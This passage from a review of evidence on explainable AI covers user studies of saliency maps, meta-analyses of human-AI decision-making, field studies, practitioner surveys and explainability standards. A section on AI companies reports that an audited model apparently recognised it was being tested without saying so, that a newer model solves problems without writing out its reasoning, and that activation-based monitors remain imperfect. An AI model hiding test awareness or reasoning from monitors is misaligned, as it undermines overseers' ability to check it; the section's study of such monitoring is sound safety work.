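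Faithfulness can still matter despite these results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that, in the same experiments, people who saw heatmaps unrelated to the AI predicted its behavior less accurately than people who saw no explanation. Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they could not tell whether their displaced heatmaps were useless or misleading.

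In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three saliency-map methods using seven automatic metrics and a study of about 166 graduates in information technology. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three pictures with heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object. They then judged which of six more pictures the classifier would get right.

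| Method | Metrics on which it scored best | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 7 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 2 of 7 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| LIME | 1 of 7 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation had the best scores overall, but people estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three points, and with every method people misjudged well over a third of the pictures, compared with the half they would misjudge by guessing. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods.

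These results could mean that faithfulness does not help people, or that the metrics failed to measure it. Grad-CAM helped people more than Guided Backpropagation did, and it was also more faithful by the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which it passed and Guided Backpropagation failed.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on the kinds of object for which a method's heatmaps scored well. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for two of the three methods, as was more overlap with the object in the picture. For several other metrics, worse scores were associated with better estimates. For example, people did better when heatmaps were less stable. These findings are fragile because they rest on only 12 kinds of object, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between objects. If the classifier's accuracy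 on one object happens to be easy to guess, any metric with an unusual value for that object can seem to affect people's estimates.

Comparisons between methods have a more basic weakness because the methods differ in more than faithfulness. Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM's colours on top of a clearly visible photograph, LIME's on top of a faint one and Guided Backpropagation's without one. They placed the original photograph above each heatmap, but people using Grad-CAM still had less work to do in matching the two.

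### Why pictures confuse the question

People can often predict an image classifier's output without an explanation, because they can recognise the object themselves. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures and a person recognises 95% of them. If the person ignores the heatmap and always predicts that the classifier will agree with them, they will be right at least 85% of the time. A better heatmap can improve predictions only in the remaining cases, so even a large difference in faithfulness may have little visible effect on accuracy. People can also guess that a classifier will fail on a blurred picture, whatever the heatmap highlights.

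This seems to have happened in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), by Nguyen and colleagues. As Baer and colleagues summarise it, the study found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people and AI classified images together, and participants often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place. Intuition can also interfere in tasks without images. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and participants tended to follow their own intuition.

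Abstract curves avoid this problem because nobody has intuitions about which bump an imaginary AI will use. The drawback is that they also exclude the relevant knowledge professionals have. A radiologist might notice that a heatmap is slightly off and mentally correct it, or might trust a wrong one because it highlights a familiar sign of disease.

### Plainly wrong explanations

Other experiments gave people deliberately wrong explanations, usually ones that did not fit the AI's answer. For example, the AI might identify one bird species while the explanation describes another. Fitting the answer is different from being faithful, because an explanation can fit the answer perfectly and still misstate how the model reached it.

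In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to identify birds with an AI that was right half the time. Non-experts were right 48.8% of the time with correct written explanations and 42.9% with incorrect ones. With explanations made up of three similar pictures, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, reports the same figures for what appear to be the same 136 people, so it does not count as a replication. In the later paper's statistical model, expertise affected joint accuracy, but the correctness of the explanation had no clear direct effect.

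Correct explanations, meaning example pictures that fit the AI's answer, could lead experts to worse decisions when that answer was wrong. Experts who had first identified a bird correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI kept their own answer 57% of the time if the pictures did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% if they did. Three matching pictures of the wrong species made the AI's mistake harder to notice than a mixed set did.

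In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues removed this complication by using an AI whose advice was always right. They asked 160 people to tell apart three styles of architecture, and then tested them again without the AI:

| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
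| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was available, people shown wrong explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones, although both groups could have scored 100% by following the advice. The abstract also describes a decline in what people could do alone afterwards, but the 9.2-point gap in the planned test was not statistically significant, and people who had seen wrong explanations still improved on their pre-experiment results. Their written descriptions of the three styles were better evidence of harm, as these scored significantly lower than those of people who had received advice without explanations.

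### Using scores to choose a method

Badly wrong explanations did harm in several of these experiments, so it makes sense to use automatic tests to reject methods that produce them. The support for choosing between two methods because one scores slightly higher is much weaker. Baer and colleagues point out that real methods could plausibly differ by as little as 85% versus 100%, but their experiment did not settle that comparison.

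This experiment was too small to show that 85% is good enough. If the true loss is 6.6 points and people vary as much as they did here, a repeat would need about 125 people per group, instead of 51, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

The 70% figure measures how much a heatmap overlapped with one region of an artificial curve, so it isn't a general minimum. A deletion score of 0.7, for example, means something different. The harm from an inaccurate explanation also depends on the material. A heatmap that is 30% off a bird's head still points to the head, but in the sentence "the film was not good", moving the highlight from "not" to "good" reverses the apparent reason for the model's output.

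The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a heatmap that correctly represented the AI also correctly represented the task. Real models make mistakes, so Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the model and the explanation separately, to test whether people notice a model's flawed reasoning when the explanation shows it correctly.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends an intermediate step in which a program simulates the user, to find out cheaply why a method fails. Tests with people need not be expensive either. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for a task that typically took 12 minutes, so paying participants in the larger repeat, with two groups of 125, would cost about £750. Loan officers or radiologists would cost far more, but a developer could use a test of this size to narrow the choice of methods before recruiting them.

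## Pooled analyses of decision experiments

An experiment with 50 people per group can easily miss a small effect or, by chance, exaggerate one. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of many experiments. Most of the meta-analyses below measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, rather than their understanding of the model.

### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

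Experiments measure performance in different units, so researchers first convert the results to a common one. Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

g = [ (M₁ − M₂) / SD ] × [ 1 − 3 / (4N − 9) ]

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, SD is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and N is the total number of participants. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to overstate differences.

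Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In one of the articles, people judged whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. Those who received AI advice with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who received only the advice. The pooled standard deviation was about 11.8 points, so g is 6 / 11.8 × 0.99, or 0.50.

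The next step is to average the g values, with more weight for the more precise ones:

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty from sampling, which shrinks as an experiment grows, and τ² is the estimated variation in true effects between experiments. Including τ² allows for the possibility that explanations help more on some tasks than others, and keeps one large experiment from dominating the average. In Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of advice with and without explanations, a result from 312 people had a weight of 15.7% and one from 18 people had 4.5%.

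### Three comparison groups, three answers

In the meal experiment, people without help were right only 46.5% of the time. Using them as the comparison group raises the g for the group with explanations from 0.50 to 2.31, although that group's score is the same.

A third comparison is with the AI working alone. Suppose loan officers judge 60% of applications correctly without help, 70% with a model's advice and 71% when the advice comes with an explanation, while the model alone gets 75% right. A researcher could correctly report that explained advice raises the officers' accuracy by 11 points, that the explanation itself adds one point, or that leaving the decision to the officers lowers accuracy by four points.

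The larger meta-analyses differ in which of these comparisons they make. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles and made the first two. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, with or without explanations. It compared the results with those of people alone, and with those of either people or AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) made the same two comparisons for generative AI.

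| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Pooled g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| | Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Any AI help against no help | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Explained against unexplained advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
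| | Haag | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Any AI help against the better of human and AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, Haag's two results mean that people score about six points higher with explained advice than with no help, and about one point higher than with unexplained advice. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

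### What the explanation adds

Haag included only classification tasks, in which each answer is right or wrong, and only experiments that gave each type of support to different people. The comparison with no help covers about 4,589 participants, and the comparison with unexplained advice covers 7,706. The result for unexplained advice agrees with the earlier one by Schemmer and colleagues, but the two analyses share some articles, so it isn't independent confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of unexplained advice.

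Average effects are a poor guide to any particular application. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall. For advice with explanations compared with advice without them, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a bank could not tell from the average whether explanations would help or harm its own officers. Haag's larger set gives a steadier estimate. Removing five unusual results out of 68 left g at 0.10 and reduced the share of variation not due to sampling error from 50% to 15%.

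Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common problems were failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups and excluding participants after assignment. The pooled effect of explained versus unexplained advice was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The difference between the three sets of studies was statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant.

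Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, and they may have differed from the others in ways besides quality. In the comparison with no help, by contrast, the low-risk studies had the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), although the difference was not significant. The average benefit of explanations is small with or without the high-risk studies. When they are excluded, even the upper end of the interval, 0.15, is less than two percentage points on a task with a standard deviation of 12.

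### Types of explanation and types of data

Compared with unexplained advice, feature attributions had a pooled effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), explanations by example 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions differs significantly from zero, but the three effects do not differ significantly from each other. This does not show that all three work equally well, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or some harm. The counterfactual group also includes "anchors", rules that state which facts are enough to keep the output the same, which is nearly the opposite of stating what would change it.

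Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. A counterfactual may suit someone exploring what would change a result but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not measure fit, so this remains a hypothesis.

Schemmer and colleagues found a larger difference between types of data. Compared with no help, advice with explanations had an effect of 0.72 on text tasks and 0.01 on table tasks. However, seven of the eight results for tables came from predicting how criminal defendants would behave, so the difference may be due to that task rather than the data format. The comparison with no help also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

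### When people and AI do better together

In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI synergy was negative on average, meaning the combination performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination outperformed people when they were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

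Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice. Part of the pattern may arise simply because overruling a much more accurate AI usually reduces accuracy.

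Neither explaining the AI's advice nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference to synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, questioned that conclusion because few of the experiments behind it let participants learn. They reanalysed all 370 results from the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants completed 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 articles included outcome feedback, where participants were told the correct answer, usually after every case.

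| Explanations | Results pooled | Synergy, g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.94. This means that the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the statistical model and its starting assumptions. Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

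This pattern makes sense if an explanation helps people only once they know what to look for in it. A loan officer who sees the outcomes might notice that the model is often wrong when its explanation relies on a short credit history, and start to overrule it in those cases. Without feedback, the same explanation may only make the advice more persuasive.

The evidence that feedback causes the difference is weak, however. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 such characteristics, one at a time, and feedback remained linked to higher synergy. But according to the list of studies in their supplement, all 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from four articles, too few to rule out other causes. The interval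 for those results also includes zero.

Two of the four articles are also in the analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations were no better than a simple confidence rating. In the other, by Alufaisan and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve on advice alone. Positive synergy in an experiment with explanations can therefore come from something other than the explanations.

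A direct test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and track their accuracy over many cases. Even if feedback worked, some users could not get it. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Saliency maps

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review whose journal version appeared in 2025, covers 68 studies of saliency maps, the heatmaps used to explain image classifiers. It does not calculate an average effect. Of the 47 studies with a comparison group that saw no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported harm. The counts exceed 47 in total because a study could find different results for different tasks or measures. They also don't reflect the size of each effect, and only about half of the 68 studies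 reported a statistical analysis.

The results depended more on the task than on the method that produced the map. Maps rarely helped people classify pictures of everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. The evidence of a benefit was strongest for finding faults in a model, such as reliance on an irrelevant cue. People who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart also did better in a later test without maps.

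Haag's analysis covers neither of these more promising uses, because it excludes experiments in which people predict what a model will do and experiments in which explanations appear only after a decision, to help with later ones. Its small average effect therefore applies to people who receive an explanation while they decide, and is not evidence against explanations for developers or for teaching.

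### Newer models and expert users

The experiments in the 2024 analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* fills part of this gap with 1,955 results from 420 articles on generative AI. It found that AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. The systems that gave explanations may also have given better advice, so this result is not evidence that the explanations caused the improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues call such comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

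The synergy estimate in *AutoAnalysis* uses only 171 of the results because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. AI agents selected the articles and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 articles at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions based on full texts.

Peer-reviewed experiments also test older models than those in use. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and average synergy may fall even if explanations get better. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average scores cannot explain why synergy arises. It models the joint performance of people and AI to separate what their interaction adds from what each contributes alone.

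There is little evidence on experts. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* found that paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants, a group broader than experts. Only six of the 68 saliency-map studies tested specialists in the subject of the pictures. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 results in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, so even its experts were not making decisions in their normal work.

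## Studies of explanations in working practice

Laboratory experiments mostly leave out the queues, interruptions and responsibility for the result that doctors and loan officers have at work. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), published online in April in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, diagnostic accuracy and opinion of the system, as well as its fit with their workflow, in both diagnosis and treatment. Efficiency here refers to the clinic's work rather than to computation.

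Benchmarks of computing time don't measure the time people spend reading explanations, which can be far longer. If a doctor sees 40 patients a day and reads each explanation for 15 seconds, reading takes ten minutes, while TreeSHAP, at 0.08 seconds per explanation, needs about three seconds. An algorithm ten times as fast would save less than three seconds a day. Computing time matters more when the model is slow, or when a bank produces thousands of explanations that hardly anyone reads. The extra reading may also bring no benefit. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with a dashboard took longer but were not significantly more accurate.

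Time pressure also makes explanations harder to use. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians testing a breast-cancer system under realistic time limits often had difficulty interpreting its explanations. The review also describes a large screening programme in which AI cut radiologists' workload by about 44%, mainly by filtering out low-risk cases. Radiologists would lose some of the time saved if they read an explanation for every case, but the review warns that errors may go unnoticed if they don't check explanations consistently.

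### What observation, experiments and surveys can establish

Suppose a hospital adds heatmaps to its X-ray software. The software's log might show that radiologists open the heatmap for 5% of scans, and someone watching them might notice that they do so mainly when they disagree with the AI. These observations would show how radiologists use heatmaps, but not whether heatmaps help. If radiologists made more mistakes on those scans, it could be because they open heatmaps for the hardest cases.

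A field experiment could test whether heatmaps affect radiologists' errors or reading time by showing them on a randomly chosen half of the scans. Any difference beyond chance would come from the heatmaps. The result would apply only to one hospital and one model, and serious errors may be too rare to compare. If radiologists miss a cancer in one scan out of 1,000, 10,000 scans without heatmaps would contain about ten misses. If they missed eight in another 10,000 scans with heatmaps, the difference could easily be due to chance.

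Researchers could use a questionnaire to learn why radiologists ignore the heatmaps, which they couldn't learn from the log or the experiment. Radiologists' opinions on whether heatmaps make them more accurate are weaker evidence, because people's ratings did not predict their performance well in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

### Fraud analysts and reviewers of papers

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an early test with professionals at Feedzai, a financial start-up whose analysts decide whether to approve or decline online purchases. The researchers used past transactions, so they already knew which were fraudulent. Analysts saw the details of each transaction and the model's score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, which traces a prediction through the splits of a decision tree. None of the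 three improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

This experiment tested the intended users on real data with the right comparison group, and its result fits the small average effect in the pooled analyses. It still differed from ordinary work, because a wrong decision about an old transaction costs nobody any money. The analysts also had to take time away from their jobs to participate. This common obstacle in field studies limits the number of decisions researchers can collect, which makes a small benefit harder to detect.

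One possible reason for the result is that these explanations show why the model gave a purchase a high score, while the analyst wants to know whether the purchase is fraudulent. An explanation that lists a large amount and a new delivery address may only repeat what the analyst can already see on the screen.

A second project supports this interpretation. Conference organisers often use a model to suggest reviewers for each paper, and a senior reviewer then picks the best match, usually in a hurry. Chen and Talwalkar's group worked with an expert on peer review to design a substitute task, in which participants matched a summary to one of several articles. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, even though most of those shown the highlights thought they helped. In one example, only the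 right article mentioned rising river levels, but SHAP's highlights did not make that passage stand out.

The researchers then tried highlighting the phrases that the two documents shared. The highlights did not explain how the model worked, but they led to better decisions than either the standard explanations or the scores alone. Developers who want to help people decide should therefore compare explanations with simpler aids that point out the relevant facts of the case.

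Chen and Talwalkar conclude that existing explanation methods are "not useful for decision-making". That is a broad claim to base on two projects, one of which used substitute participants and a substitute task. Chen and Talwalkar do also cite other studies with similar results. Neither project tested whether explanations help developers find faults in a model.

Their group also developed a cheaper preliminary test called SimEvals. It trains a program to give the right answer from the information a user would see, such as the transaction, the score and the explanation. If adding the explanation doesn't improve the program's performance, the explanation probably adds little usable information. At Feedzai, the test matched the negative result from the analysts. A positive result would be less informative, because a program may pick up patterns that people overlook.

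### Doctors and their patients

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI. The advice came with one of three types of explanation or with none. The researchers also took into account whether the advice and the explanation were correct. Written explanations led to overreliance, much as chatting with a language model did in the loan experiment, although written explanations and heatmaps complemented each other. The participants were judging images in a study rather than treating their own patients.

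Few studies get even this close to practice. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 274 papers on healthcare applications. They excluded most of them:

| Reason for exclusion | Papers |
|---|---|
| No study with users | 84 |
| Did not evaluate the explanation | 39 |
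| People simulated the AI | 19 |
| Too little detail about the study | 19 |
| Participants lacked relevant knowledge | 18 |
| No AI component, or not peer-reviewed | 13 |

The remaining 82 papers tested explanations from a working AI system on suitable users, though not necessarily during their normal work. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that researchers have not sufficiently validated the value of explanations in real-world settings.

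Two reviews from 2026 also found a lack of evidence that explanations improve care in narrower fields. According to *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, heatmaps for children's eye diseases often highlighted the right anatomy, such as the tumour in retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, but the effect of such explanations on doctors' decisions and patients' safety remained untested. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, on diabetes and other hormonal diseases, found many explanations but little proof that they improved clinical work. It calls explainability "an inspection layer, not a clinical endpoint". An explanation may help a doctor spot an implausible risk factor, but this does not establish that patients fare better.

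Many clinicians nevertheless want more explanation. *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology* reports 65 responses from people who tried cancer-imaging models on a shared platform. Of the respondents, 49% could imagine using the model in their workflow, and 52% thought it would speed up diagnosis or reporting. Only 41% said they could clearly explain the AI's findings to patients, and only 23% agreed that they did not miss additional explanations.

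The platform's developers take these answers as a reason to add heatmaps, lists of important features or similar past cases. The survey shows a demand for explanations, but it can't show whether these types would meet that demand. A patient may want to know how certain the diagnosis is and what happens next, and a heatmap of influential pixels shows neither. The 23% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the other 77% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

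### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only models readable by design, so the main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose several answers to each question:

| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
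| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| How did you check that it was correct? | Compared it with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| | Quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | User study | 11.8% |
| | Did not check | 23.5% |
| What problems did you have? | Not knowing how to check quality | 44.1% |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% |
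| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% |
| | Lack of computing resources or data | 29.4% |
| How much did it help? | Significantly | 44.1% |
| | Moderately | 32.4% |
| | Slightly | 14.7% |
| | Not at all | 2.9% |

These answers suggest that practitioners choose methods based more on convenience and reputation than on evidence. They have not settled on a standard method either. Feature attribution was by far the most common type, but its 24 users named 16 different methods.

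The most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Five of the eight people who did not check their explanations also relied on plausibility, because they assumed explanations were correct if they matched their expectations.

A lack of computing resources was an obstacle, but not the main one. Ten people reported lacking computing resources or data, compared with 13 who struggled to fit explanations into their work and 15 who did not know how to check them. Because the first answer combines computing resources with data, fewer than ten people may have lacked computing resources.

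Fifteen respondents said the explanations had helped significantly, but what counts as help depends on the goal. Some 58.8% wanted to enhance trust, and the same share wanted to understand patterns in data. A misleading explanation can raise trust, so someone with that goal might call it a success. Debugging, mentioned by 52.9%, is easier to judge because a developer can check whether fixing the suspected fault improved the model. Only three respondents mentioned compliance with regulations.

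Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Respondents may also have chosen to describe a project that went well. About 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Even with a random sample of 34 people, a result of 44.1% would be consistent with a true share between about 29% and 61%. The researchers also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood and misused.

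All nine people who had used only readable models said the models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly. None reported a lack of computing resources or data. The nine had chosen readable models themselves, perhaps for problems suited to such models, so their satisfaction does not show that the 34 would have done better with the same approach.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners ignore automatic metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. This is plausible, but the survey respondents reported which checks they used, not why they left out the others. Lack of time or not knowing of a suitable metric would explain their answers equally well.

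### Explanations inside AI companies

AI companies also use explanations themselves, to find out what goes on inside their language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool translates the numbers in the model's activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two further language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

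1. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair when the recreated numbers are close to the original ones.

A vague description makes the numbers hard to recreate, so training favours informative text, but it does not directly reward text for being readable or true. In principle, the two models could come to use words to encode information unrelated to their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the tool's findings with other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

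By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, according to Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic therefore uses them only alongside other protections.

The company wants such monitors because reading a model's output may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. The cause of an incident often depends on what the model was processing when it acted.

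Because of these needs, the team, which used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress.

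Lindsey's account is Anthropic's report on its own tools. It is good evidence that the company uses them, and the admission that they are not fully reliable is credible because it does not flatter the company. Judging how well the monitors work would require knowing what share of known problems they catch, how many of those a reader of the output would miss, and how often the monitors raise false alarms. False alarms matter because serious problems are presumably rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a problem, a monitor that caught 90% of problems and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would raise about 111 false alarms for each real problem it caught, and someone would have to check them all.

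## Published standards and shared study protocols

Many practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not know how to check an explanation's quality. An agreed standard could help them, but people use "standard" to mean at least four things. A vocabulary defines terms. Guidance helps developers choose a method. A test procedure with a pass mark lets an outsider decide whether an explanation is good enough. A legal duty requires someone to give an explanation, even if there is no agreed way to test it. A bank that says it follows a standard on explainability may therefore not have tested its explanations.

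### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, in September 2025. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing or that lack the agreement needed for a full International Standard. The document combines a vocabulary with guidance on methods for use from a system's first plans to its retirement.

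It lists ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, users, auditors, public authorities and the people a system affects. Their objectives differ. A developer wants to find and fix bugs, a user has to decide how much to rely on the system, and a service provider may need to show that it complies with the law.

The specification sorts methods by four sets of properties. The last column below applies them to an invented case, a list of Shapley values that a loan officer sees next to an application:

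| Properties | Some of the headings | Shapley values for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation needs | Audience's expertise, scope, completeness, depth | Knows lending but not AI; one decision |
| Form | Numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, interactive | Numeric |
| Technical approach | Empirical analysis, post-hoc interpretation, interpretable components, design of the system or task | Post-hoc interpretation |
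| Technical constraints | Range of models, transparency required, display required | Any model; needs only its outputs; a short list |

No heading concerns computing cost, so the classification does not separate a method that takes a second from one that takes an hour.

ISO/IEC's public draft of March 2025 contains a longer set of definitions, which may differ from the final ones. It splits the term "black box" in two. A closed box gives users only its outputs, while an opaque box has no intelligible structure. For example, a short decision tree that a company offers only over the internet is closed but not opaque, while the reverse is true of a large language model whose weights anyone can download.

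The draft also defines an explanation broadly, as an expression of either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is enough to support the decision, but need not have affected it. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and she also has debts that would justify a refusal. Under the draft's definition, naming the debts counts as an explanation, even though it is not faithful. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended a similar view at a 2025 seminar, arguing that an explanation should show why a conclusion is valid and need not reflect how the model reached it. Such an explanation may suit someone checking a scientific answer, but it would not help a regulator looking for discrimination.

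About two pages of TS 6254 deal with evaluating explanations, but it does not appear to set a measurable threshold for them to meet. Its stated purpose is to describe methods and advise on their use, and neither its scope nor the draft's definitions include such a threshold.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a shorter set of requirements four years earlier. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should meet four principles:

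- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness, and it would rule out the explanation that named the applicant's debts. The principle of knowledge limits would require a bird classifier to detect that a picture of an apple is outside its task. None of the seven desiderata of Dembinsky and colleagues matches this principle, and Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing for it.

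The principles contain no thresholds. NIST presented them as a roadmap for developing measures later. Accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, because a full account of a model may be too detailed for its audience and a simple one may leave out important steps. Phillips and colleagues therefore wanted measures of accuracy to allow for different levels of detail.

"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" also evaluates how well people meet its principles. Psychologists have found that people often misreport the reasons for their own decisions, and sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. A loan officer's explanation could therefore fail the accuracy principle too. Anyone who sets a pass mark for software has to decide whether the software should do better than the person it assists.

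### IEEE's standards

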